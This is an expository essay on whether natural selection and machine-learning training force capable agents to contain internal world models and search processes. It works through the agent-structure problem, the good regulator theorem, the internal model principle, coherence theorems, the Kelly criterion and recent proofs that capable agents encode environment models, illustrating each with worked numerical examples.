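# How natural selection and machine-learning training shape the internal structure of agents

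## Selection, behaviour and internal structure

Natural selection and the training of artificial neural networks both produce capable agents without anyone designing their internal structure. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as an animal, a robot's controller or a chess program. Evolution and training are both selection processes, which keep or strengthen variants according to how well they perform. Performance depends mostly on behaviour, meaning which action the agent takes after each observation. Two agents that act identically in every situation they meet get the same score, even if one applies a general method and the other looks up its actions in a long list.

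It is therefore not obvious why selection on behaviour should favour any particular internal structure, meaning the way the computation inside an agent is organised. Researchers have asked when such selection produces an organised structure, such as an internal map or a planning procedure, and when it produces a collection of separate tricks. The question has practical importance for AI safety. Developers already measure how well their systems perform. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, points out in its short statement *Agent structure problem* that a proven link from performance to structure would let developers bound how agent-like a system is from its outward behaviour. If no such link exists, reliable systems without an agent's structure are possible, and the group expects those to be less dangerous.

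### How selection reaches the inside

Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that their offspring inherit some of that variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their young inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads through the population over many generations. A heritable change in muscle or lung that gave the same speed with the same drawbacks would have spread in the same way.

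However, brain tissue uses food, so an animal that can produce the same behaviour with less of it may outcompete others. When two internal designs produce the same results and use the same resources, selection does not favour either, and which one persists is a matter of chance.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works on a single network instead of a population. The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, often many billions of them. A second formula, the loss, measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The training program calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

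$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. The program repeats this over new batches, perhaps millions of times. People often compare the process to walking downhill in fog, because each step depends only on the local slope.

The training loss usually depends only on a network's outputs, but its gradient also depends on the weights that produce them. Two networks with identical outputs can have quite different weights, so a small change to one weight can affect each network differently. Internal structure therefore affects which improvements a small change can produce, even when it doesn't affect the current loss. The same holds for organisms, since the effect of a mutation depends on the body in which it occurs.

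A reader's comment on the essay *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) suggests another difference between evolution and gradient descent that might affect internal structure. Mutations arise at random and succeed or fail over a whole lifetime, so a mechanism that helps in many situations gains an advantage from each of them. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to do better on particular examples, which could favour narrow, local fixes. Another commenter replied that most evolved intelligence is rather narrow too, and that humans are an outlier. Neither commenter offered measurements, so the contrast remains a conjecture.

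Reinforcement learning extends training to agents that act over many steps. The environment returns a number, called the reward, instead of the correct action. The training procedure makes actions that led to more reward more likely, in many systems by gradient descent on a network's weights. This improves the policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and its goal, if it has one. Many different mechanisms can implement the same policy.

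Theorists measure how good a policy is by its regret, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance on the task. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines regret as $1 - V/V^*$, where $V$ is the agent's chance of success and $V^*$ is the best achievable chance. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the agent succeeds 72% of the time, the agent's regret is 0.2.

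### A robot on a grid

Consider a robot that moves one cell at a time on a square grid, with walls between some neighbouring cells. Someone names a goal cell, and the robot must take a shortest route there from wherever it is. Every cell is reachable.

A lookup table is one controller that does this perfectly. It stores an output for every input and computes nothing. Each row gives the next move for one pair of current cell and goal cell, and the robot looks up a new row after each move. A 5 by 5 grid has 25 cells, and each can pair with 24 different goals, so the table needs 25 × 24 = 600 rows. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 cells, so the table needs 10,000 × 9,999 = 99,990,000 rows.

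Another controller stores a map and a route-finding procedure. The map records whether a wall stands on each border between neighbouring cells, which takes 40 yes-or-no entries on the small grid and 19,800 on the large one. The procedure marks the goal 0, its open neighbours 1, their unmarked open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the robot. The robot then steps to an open neighbour with a lower number. The instructions stay the same length however large the grid is.

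The map is a simple world model, which is information that predicts what the environment will do next, given an action. The controller can use it to work out that a step east from a certain cell will hit a wall. The map and the route-finder also show modularity, the division of a network into parts with many connections inside each part and few between parts. The route-finder uses the map only to check for walls, so an engineer could replace either part and keep the other. Researchers often measure modularity with a score called Q, which compares the share of connections that fall inside the parts with the share expected by chance.

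An ad hoc solution falls between these two controllers and outright failure. It is a collection of special-case rules that works on the cases selected for but has no general organisation. A robot that had practised only a few dozen trips might manage with "go along the row first, then the column, and pass the long wall on its left". Some tasks are so easy that one crude rule covers every case. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair, a researcher at Dovetail, gives the example of mazes without loops, where a policy of following the left-hand wall always reaches the exit without a map or a plan.

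Suppose a selection process tests controllers on all 600 trips of the small grid and counts only correct moves. The table and the map both have zero regret, so the test gives no reason to expect one over the other. Other conditions favour the map. A memory limit rules out the table on large grids. If someone adds or removes a wall, one entry in the map changes, while an unknown number of rows in the table become wrong. If training covers only some of the trips, a table filled in from those trips has blank rows for the rest. But a process that severely penalised delay and put no penalty on memory use would favour the table, because on the large grid the route-finder may have to mark thousands of cells before the robot takes its first step, while the table needs only one lookup.

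### From Garrabrant's question to the agent-like structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He dealt with the apparent counterexample of the lookup table by including the table's history. Someone or something had to fill in the 600 rows, and the obvious way to do so is to run a route-finder 600 times. On this reading, the architecture may lie in the process that produced the agent and not in the agent itself. This preserves the principle but makes it less useful for working out what is inside a trained network, because that process could simply be evolution or gradient descent.

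John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned the question into a research programme with *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about which internal features a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth describes these features in terms of an agent's "type signature", which covers the agent's high-level components and how to represent them, what passes between the components and the outside world, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical system. Each theorem would typically assume some parts of the type signature and derive others. Some older results about rational betting already have roughly this form, and Wentworth hoped for better ones whose assumptions real organisms and trained networks satisfy.

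A year later, Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) set out the most ambitious target. The aim is to prove that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system grows or the optimisation behind it gets stronger. No one had proved this at the time, and another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof.

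Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan that solves it, while exchanging almost no other information with the rest of the system. It need not try every action in turn. The world model must also be a distinct part, one that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The robot's map and route-finder would qualify if they could handle a wide enough range of problems. Wentworth gives "no credit" for a proof that an agent merely acts as if it had these parts. A theorem restricted to environments that the agent can see in full would not count either, since agents in the everyday world cannot see everything.

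Commenters looked for counterexamples. One was a virus, which steers a large population towards coughing but has no plan. The reply was that this steering is not robust, because immune systems adapt, people invent vaccines, and an unchanging virus cannot respond. A virus that evolves can, but then it is hard to say where the world model is, or whether there is one. If there is, it seems to be spread across the whole process of mutation and selection.

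Alex Flint raised a more fundamental objection in a comment, comparing an agent that first models the world and then plans with one that mixes the two. The second agent starts with some plan, samples several possible world models and scores each by how well it fits the observations. It then adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work under each model, in proportion to that model's score, and repeats the process. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as the first agent, but it never stores a best model or a set of beliefs, and someone reading its machine code could struggle to tell which part was modelling and which was planning. If every agent that separates modelling from planning has an equivalent like this, good performance alone can't guarantee the separation. However, Flint's version generally needs more computation, so Flint suggested trying to prove that the most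 efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate. As with the grid robot, the argument then depends on the resources an agent uses rather than on its performance alone.

### Whether anyone has proved it

The problem remains open. LessWrong's index page on it, *Agent-Structure Problem*, still posed it as a question in March 2026, and Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". In a 2024 attempt, Altair runs every policy in a class through every environment in a class, discards the policies that score too low or take too long to describe, and asks how much agent structure the rest must have. Ideally, one could then calculate a network's minimum amount of agent structure from its size, running time and performance. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because "agent structure" is undefined and so there is nothing definite to prove. Wentworth's research plan, *The Plan* (2025),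 still begins with sorting out "fundamental confusions about agency".

Researchers have made progress on narrower statements. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of their environment. Nayebi extended results of this kind to agents that see only part of their environment and perform well on average but not perfectly. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. All three results concern the information an agent carries, but none establishes that this information sits in a separate part that a search process consults, which is the conclusion Wentworth asked for.

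### Whether "agent" is the right category

Another worry is that the programme starts from the wrong concept. In a mostly admiring review of Wentworth's 2021 post, the pseudonymous DragonGod doubted that "agent" is the "true name" of the systems that matter. The review's example was the base language model, a network trained only to predict text. Such a model is powerful but doesn't obviously pursue anything, so theorems about agents might not apply to it. DragonGod proposed speaking of "artifacts" of optimisation instead, and asking what properties a given objective selects for, whether or not the result looks like an agent.

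The example is somewhat dated, since developers now train language models further with reinforcement learning and run them with tools on long tasks, but the doubt remains. The 2026 essay on shallow circuits is by a writer who would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would be nearly uncontrollable optimisers, and who finds that current models mostly are not. The writer thinks this is because a language model is something like an enormous lookup table whose entries are short computations that combine with one another. The writer concedes that long written chains of reasoning complicate this explanation, and commenters argued that simple steps in sequence can add up to a search. The writer also infers from models' behaviour that they lack structure, which is no safer than inferring from behaviour that they have it.

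Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, goes further and treats agency as a modelling choice. On this view, an observer who credits a system with memory or a grasp of other minds is adopting a compressed description because it predicts well. That may be right about the word "agent", but it does not settle questions about internal structure. Whether the grid robot contains a separate record of the walls does not depend on how anyone describes the robot, and DragonGod's wider formulation leaves room for that question.

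### Sufficient, necessary, or found by search

Three claims are easy to run together here, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a structure is sufficient for success, meaning that an agent with it can do well. The map and route-finder are sufficient in the grid example because a robot built with them reaches its destination. Control theorists established sufficiency far more generally decades ago. They showed that when the environment is only partly visible, an engineer can write an optimal controller in terms of a belief state, a summary of past observations that suffices to predict future ones. Nayebi stresses that these classical results show that a good controller can work this way, but leave open whether it has to.

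The stronger claim that every agent that does well must have the structure is false for a separate map and route-finder on a fixed grid, because the 600-row table does well without these separate parts. However, an agent that performs perfectly on every trip must still contain the information in the map. In the table, the first move from a cell to an adjacent one is the direct step if there is no wall between them and a detour if there is, so 40 lookups recover the whole map of the small grid. This requirement covers only what the tasks test: if no trip ever crossed the eastern half of the grid, perfect performance would not require any information about the walls there.

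The remaining claim is that evolution or gradient descent, from its actual starting point and by the small steps available to it, arrives at the structure. A compact design can outperform every alternative and still be unreachable because every path to it passes through worse designs. Search may also settle on the map when a table would have scored just as well. If the structure were proved necessary for a given level of performance, any agent known to reach that level would have to have it, however the agent arose, and the biases of the search would not matter in that case. When the structure is only known to be sufficient, finding out whether an agent has it requires studying the search process or examining the agent's internals.

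## Classical theorems about controllers and bettors

Long before anyone trained large neural networks, researchers tried to prove that success requires a particular internal structure. Some studied controllers, which hold a quantity steady against disturbances, and others studied bettors, which risk a resource under uncertainty. Most of their theorems prove much less about internal structure than people still claim when they cite them as proof that a capable agent must contain a world model or a goal.

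### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system whose state $S$ varies at random, a regulator that responds with an action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends only on $S$ and $R$. For a thermostat, $S$ might be the weather, $R$ the heating and $Z$ the temperature of the room. They call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

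$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. It does not measure whether the outcomes are desirable. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Alfred Harwood repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which is successful by this measure.

The main step of the proof is that a regulator should never choose at random between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same system state. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution more lopsided, which lowers the entropy. Harwood's example has three equally likely system states. The regulator always produces outcome $z_1$ in two of them, and in the third it tosses a coin between $z_1$ and $z_3$. Outcome $z_1$ then occurs five times in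 six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces $z_1$ in the third state too, the entropy falls to zero.

Several actions may still lead to the same outcome, and a regulator could pick among them at random without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby count this randomness as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator doesn't randomize, so its action is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$. They acknowledge that more complicated regulators can be just as successful without having this form.

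They use "model" to mean only that function. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate efficiently. But a function can give the same output for every input. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in the hole. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is a simplest optimal regulator. That constant angle is a function of the hole's position, but it carries no information about where the hole is.

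*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to $S$, so a regulator that merely copies $S$ to its output would count as a model, even though it has nothing to work out. It extends the argument to regulators that have imperfect information and maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The output of the simplest optimal regulator is then a function of the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each system state given what the regulator has observed. This result still concerns only behaviour, so the actual regulator may act as if it calculates the posterior without doing so.

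### Wentworth's repair

To reach a conclusion about internal structure, Wentworth changes the set-up so that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first receives an observation $X$ and compresses it into a summary $M$. It then receives $Y$, which determines the task, or "game", and acts using only $M$ and $Y$. Wentworth requires the regulator to play optimally and $M$ to contain as little information as optimal play allows. The games must also vary enough that any two different posteriors require different play in at least one game.

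For example, suppose a box contains a red ball or a blue ball with equal probability. The regulator gets three glimpses, each of which shows the right colour 70% of the time. Someone then offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is red, at a price it could not know in advance. The glimpses can come in eight sequences, but only the number of reds matters:

| Red glimpses | Probability that the ball is red | Buys at 20 cents | Buys at 50 cents | Buys at 80 cents |
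|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.30 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 0.07 | no | no | no |

If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the regulator only needs to store whether most of the glimpses were red. If all three prices are possible, it has to distinguish the four cases, but it still doesn't need to store the order of the colours.

The general proof has the same two halves. If two observations give the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem in every game, so a minimal summary doesn't distinguish them. If their posteriors differ, the best play differs in some game, and merging them would make play worse there. The summary $M$ therefore matches the posterior one to one.

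This improves on the 1970 theorem because it identifies a place in the regulator that must hold particular information. It does not determine the form of that information. The ticket buyer could store the number of reds and look up its purchases in the table above without calculating a probability. The theorem also does not imply that the regulator plans.

The conditions are also hard to meet, since evolution and training rarely find exact optima and may have little reason to minimise stored information. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a weaker version for neural networks, in which training gradually leads a network to store whichever distinctions have mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth basically agreed, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would take careful work to identify which parts correspond to $X$, $M$ and $Y$.

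### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, avoid these conditions by redefining what it means to have a model. They require only that, from some starting states, the agent and its environment stay forever within a set of good states. An observer can then choose a set of good joint states that the system never leaves and list the environment states paired with each internal state of the agent in that set. Each list works as a belief that the environment is in one of the listed states. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensory input.

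Every successful regulator has a model in this sense, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer assigns it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They regard a model as part of an observer's interpretation, not as a property of the system alone. Because the theorem is this general, it can't distinguish an agent with an organised world model from one without.

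Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, instead measures how much information a regulator and its world share. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits by which turning on the regulator reduces the length of the shortest program that reproduces the world's output, and $M$ the number of bits the regulator and world share. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times $2^{M-\Delta}$. When $\Delta$ is large, any particular pair that shares little information is therefore improbable. However, the bound applies to each pair separately, so it makes low sharing improbable overall only if there are not too many such pairs. The shared information also need not be a working copy of the world.

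### The internal model principle

Control theorists reached a more specific conclusion by requiring that regulation still work despite small errors in the design. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. They proved that a controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates if it is to regulate perfectly despite small changes in the system's parameters. The feedback loop must also contain a model of the dynamics of the disturbances and of any signal the controller has to follow.

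A small example shows what this means. Let $x$ be a room's deviation from its target temperature, $u$ the controller's output and $d$ a constant disturbance of 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + d$$

A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the current error. With a gain of 9, $u = -9x$, so the temperature settles where $0 = -10x + 1$, leaving an error of 0.1. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but no finite gain removes it, because at zero error the controller's output would be zero and the disturbance would push the temperature away again.

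An integral controller keeps a running total $z$ of past errors, so $dz/dt = x$, and sets $u = -z$. The total changes as long as there is any error, so the system can only come to rest at $x = 0$. It settles there after diminishing swings, with $z = 1$ and $u = -1$.

A controller with a fixed output of $-1$ would also cancel this disturbance. But if the disturbance rose to 1.2, the fixed controller would leave an error of 0.2. If the heater were 10% stronger than its designer believed, the error would be $-0.1$. The integral controller would return the error to zero in both cases.

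A controller driven by errors receives no signal once regulation is perfect, yet it must keep producing the output that cancels the disturbance, so its own dynamics must generate that output. An integrator can do this for a constant disturbance, which satisfies $dd/dt = 0$, because an integrator with no input satisfies the same equation, $dz/dt = 0$. If the disturbance were a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency. Engineers use integrators routinely, and some bacteria have an equivalent.

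The result also corrects Conant and Ashby's 1970 view that regulation by error is "primitive" because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. An integrator can't prevent the initial swings, but it removes the lasting error completely.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a more abstract version for systems with finitely many states, linear or not. It assumes that regulation eventually becomes perfect, that the environment affects the controller only when there is an error, and that the controller's sequence of states is enough to identify the environment's state. Suppose two environment states corresponded to the same controller state during perfect regulation. With no error to influence it, the controller would go through the same sequence in both cases, so the sequence could not identify the environment's state, which contradicts the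 last assumption. Each environment state must therefore have its own controller state, and the controller's dynamics copy the environment's.

This abstract version counts some strange things as models. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood points out that two accurate clocks in different towns meet its conditions. Either clock's state reveals the other's, but hitting one with a hammer has no effect on the other. The theorem also assumes that the environment is deterministic, since a controller running by itself could not track random events. Thobani argues that a real model should make predictions about the target system that help guide the agent's behaviour. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principle's model corresponds to a Bayesian reasoner, but a very limited one whose beliefs change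 with time and never depend on what it observes.

The linear theorem is less open to such examples, because its controller must cancel the disturbance even when parameters change. Of the classical results, it comes closest to proving that success requires a specific internal component. But that component can be very small. The integrator encodes the assumption that the disturbance is constant, and nothing about the room, the heater or the weather. Ruffini notes that the theorem has no complete equivalent for nonlinear systems without further assumptions about their structure.

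### Coherence theorems

The coherence theorems concern bettors and connect consistent choice with maximising expected utility. They include Dutch book arguments and theorems by Leonard Savage and Abraham Wald. A typical one shows that unless an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, another available strategy dominates the agent's own, doing at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.

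The simplest case is a money pump. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. After three swaps it holds what it started with and has lost three cents.

Probabilities enter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent chooses what to take on a walk, with these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 8 |
| Thin raincoat | 2 | 5 |

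Neither the umbrella nor taking nothing beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, with an average of 2.5 in rain and 5.5 when it is dry. The raincoat is also not the best choice at any probability of rain, because taking nothing is better below 60% and the umbrella is better above 40%.

The proof that these two failures go together is geometric. Each strategy is a point on a graph, with its payoff in rain on one axis and in dry weather on the other. Random mixtures of strategies fill in the space between the points to form a shape without dents. An undominated strategy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the odds of rain at which the strategy maximises expected utility.

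The probabilities thus come from a line a mathematician draws, and need not exist anywhere in the agent. Someone who always carries an umbrella is undominated and does not need a forecast. The grid robot's 600-row lookup table also maximises expected utility if utility depends on reaching the goal quickly. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the actions the agent takes and 0 to everything else. The theorems restrict behaviour only once someone has specified which outcomes the agent can care about, and even then they do not restrict its internal structure.

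These theorems' assumptions fit some selected agents better than others. A money pump requires a resource like money, which the agent can spend in any decision and which makes losses in different decisions comparable. Traders have such a resource, but an animal has stored energy, and it can't always exchange a few calories for less risk from predators. The environment must also offer the sequence of trades that would ruin the agent, because selection does not penalise an inconsistency that never causes a loss.

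### Subagents

The standard theorems also assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. They further assume that its choices do not depend on an internal state, such as a memory of past trades. Wentworth drops both assumptions in his subagents argument.

Suppose a two-member committee accepts a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses. One member prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A, so the committee won't swap either for the other. A single utility function could represent this only by assigning A and B equal utility. Both members like a third option, A⁻, slightly less than A, but the first still prefers A⁻ to B and the second still prefers B to A⁻. The committee won't swap A⁻ for B or B for A⁻, so A⁻ and B must also have equal utility. But the committee will swap A⁻ for A, which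 requires A to have higher utility than A⁻, so no single utility function fits.

Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because every swap it accepts benefits someone and harms no one. Wentworth concludes that the goals of agents with internal state take the form of Pareto optimality over several utility functions, meaning that no alternative would benefit one member without harming another. Financial markets are the usual example, because they offer few sure profits but generally do not behave like a single trader. Wentworth proved the version without probabilities but only conjectured the version with them.

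However, a committee that vetoes swaps one at a time can miss good bargains. Suppose one proposal gives the first member 10 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and another does the reverse. The committee rejects both, although accepting both would leave each member 9 units better off. If members who agree on the probabilities can strike bargains, including randomised ones, across all their decisions, the geometry of the raincoat example applies again, with members in place of weather. Every Pareto-optimal strategy then maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the committee behaves like a single agent. Whether selection favours several goals or one may therefore depend on whether an agent can make such bargains internally. Even where several utility functions describe an agent's choices best, they need not correspond to separate parts inside it.

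### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion describes how one strategy comes to prevail over others, whereas a coherence theorem only compares strategies. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the criterion in 1956. It concerns bettors who make a long series of independent bets and can stake any fraction of their current wealth on each.

Take a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. A bettor who stakes a fraction $f$ multiplies their wealth by $1+f$ after a win and by $1-f$ after a loss. The average change in the logarithm of wealth is

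$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

Log wealth grows fastest at $f = 0.2$, by about 0.020 a bet on average. At $f = 0.5$ it shrinks by about 0.034 a bet, even though every bet is favourable.

Suppose a Kelly bettor, who stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss, and another bettor, who stakes 50%, start with equal wealth, bet on the same 100 tosses and win 60. The Kelly bettor's wealth grows by a factor of $1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40} \approx 7.5$. The other's changes by a factor of $1.5^{60} \times 0.5^{40} \approx 0.033$. The Kelly bettor ends with about 99.6% of their combined wealth.

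This happens because wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so changes in log wealth add up. By the law of large numbers, the average change per bet approaches $g(f)$. The gap between the two bettors' log wealth therefore grows in proportion to the number of bets, while luck typically shifts it only in proportion to the square root of that number. As a result, the ratio of their wealth grows exponentially. The same holds against any other fixed stake, so the Kelly bettor's share approaches 100%, whether or not any bettor has logarithmic utility.

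The reckless bettor does better on average, because expected wealth grows by 10% a bet at a 50% stake and by only 4% at a 20% stake. That average comes from a few extremely lucky runs. In a very large population where each bettor has a separate coin, the lucky few can keep the reckless group's total wealth ahead for a long time. When everyone bets on the same coin, they all win or lose together, and the Kelly bettors pull ahead much sooner. Biologists apply similar reasoning to bet-hedging in plants, where a bad year affects all of a plant's offspring at once.

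If the bet never changes, a bettor needs little internal structure to meet the criterion, since "stake a fifth" is a sufficient rule and involves no logarithms or probabilities. If the chance of winning, $p$, varies from one even-odds bet to the next, the best stake on each favourable bet is $2p - 1$. An observer could work out $p$ from these stakes, so a bettor who always stakes the right amount must have information about the probabilities. As with Wentworth's regulator, the bettor needs this information because the bets vary.

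## Proofs that capable agents encode a model of their environment

Since 2024, several researchers have proved that if an agent acts over many steps and does well on a wide range of tasks, an outsider could calculate how its environment behaves from the agent's choices or from its estimates of future reward. The proofs build on the idea that an observer can work out the odds from a bettor's stakes if the bettor always stakes the right amount and the odds vary from one bet to the next.

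*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, which records what influences what. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a robot can forecast storms from the needle without knowing which causes which. If someone bends the needle, the forecasts will go wrong unless the robot knows that the needle has no effect on the weather. Nayebi points out that the proof assumes a limit on the agent's worst-case regret, not just its average regret, and covers only agents that never choose at random.

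### One environment, many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities never change. Every state can be reached from every other. A world model here is a set of estimates of those transition probabilities.

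The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should look for the engineer if the repair rarely works, so a good choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed.

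The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ is a limit on its regret: for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For any such agent that doesn't randomise, the theorem gives a way to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

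If $P = 0.7$ and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.145 for goals of depth 21 and 0.014 for goals of depth 2,001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, the error is still at most 0.046 for goals of depth 2,001.

The bound is zero when $P$ is 0 or 1. An agent that attempts something impossible always fails, so it can't keep its failure rate under any limit below 1. Even a poor agent of this kind must therefore distinguish the impossible from the certain. The walls in the grid robot's world are an example.

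### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof turns each probability into a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time and later swings shut. Its goal is either to switch on a red lamp and then open the door more than $k$ times in ten pushes, or to switch on a green lamp and then open it at most $k$ times. The robot's choice of lamp is a bet on how many times the door will open. After choosing, the robot can only return to the door and push, and it can always get back there eventually, so its chance of success depends on the bet and on how often the door opens.

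An optimal robot picks whichever side is more likely:

| $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | at most 8 |

It bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ from 0 to 6, and on "at most $k$" from 7 upwards. Nayebi converts these bets into an estimate with the formula

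$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n} b_k - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $b_k$ is the probability that the agent bets on "more than $k$" and $n$ is now the number of attempts. The first seven bets contribute 1 each and the others contribute 0, so the estimate is $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$.

A door that opened anywhere from about 65% to 74% of the time would produce the same eleven bets, so the answer is only close to 0.7. Longer goals force the robot to distinguish between closer probabilities. With 100 pushes, it switches at $k = 70$, and the estimate is 0.695. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, so a goal with ten pushes plus the opening bet has depth 21.

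A less competent robot can get the close bets wrong. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may pick either side at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, where the less likely side is more than half as likely as the other. It must pick the more likely side in every other bet. Its first "at most" bet therefore comes at $k = 6$, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

The test can miss rare events. If the door opened less than about 6.7% of the time, the best bet on ten pushes would be "at most $k$" for every $k$, so the robot would have no reason to distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

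### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and a second theorem shows that no proof could give one. Suppose an agent's goals all concern the next state, and pushing the door is as likely to open it as kicking it. Both actions are then optimal, whether the chance that the door opens is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choice reveals nothing about that chance. In general, the choices of an optimal agent of this kind can show that one action is at least as likely to work as another, but they put no limit on any single probability.

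Such an agent may still have a model, but it doesn't need one. Nayebi connects this to the constant actions that the good regulator theorem counts as models. Such actions may be enough for immediate control, but they fail once tasks require coordination over several steps.

### Extracting a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience under random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. A program then presented each agent with pairs of goals and estimated the probabilities from its responses.

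With 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, the estimates were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps and a depth of 200 or more, the average error was 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption for any failure rate below 1. The average error still fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth the agents could handle, as the bound suggests. This is encouraging because real agents will rarely satisfy a guarantee that covers every goal.

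Longer goals reduced the error only slightly when the agent had little experience. After 500 random steps, raising the depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error from 0.171 to 0.155. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so the agent had tried each one only about five times, and further questioning cannot reveal what it did not learn.

The agents in this experiment were model-based, however. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment shows that the program can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

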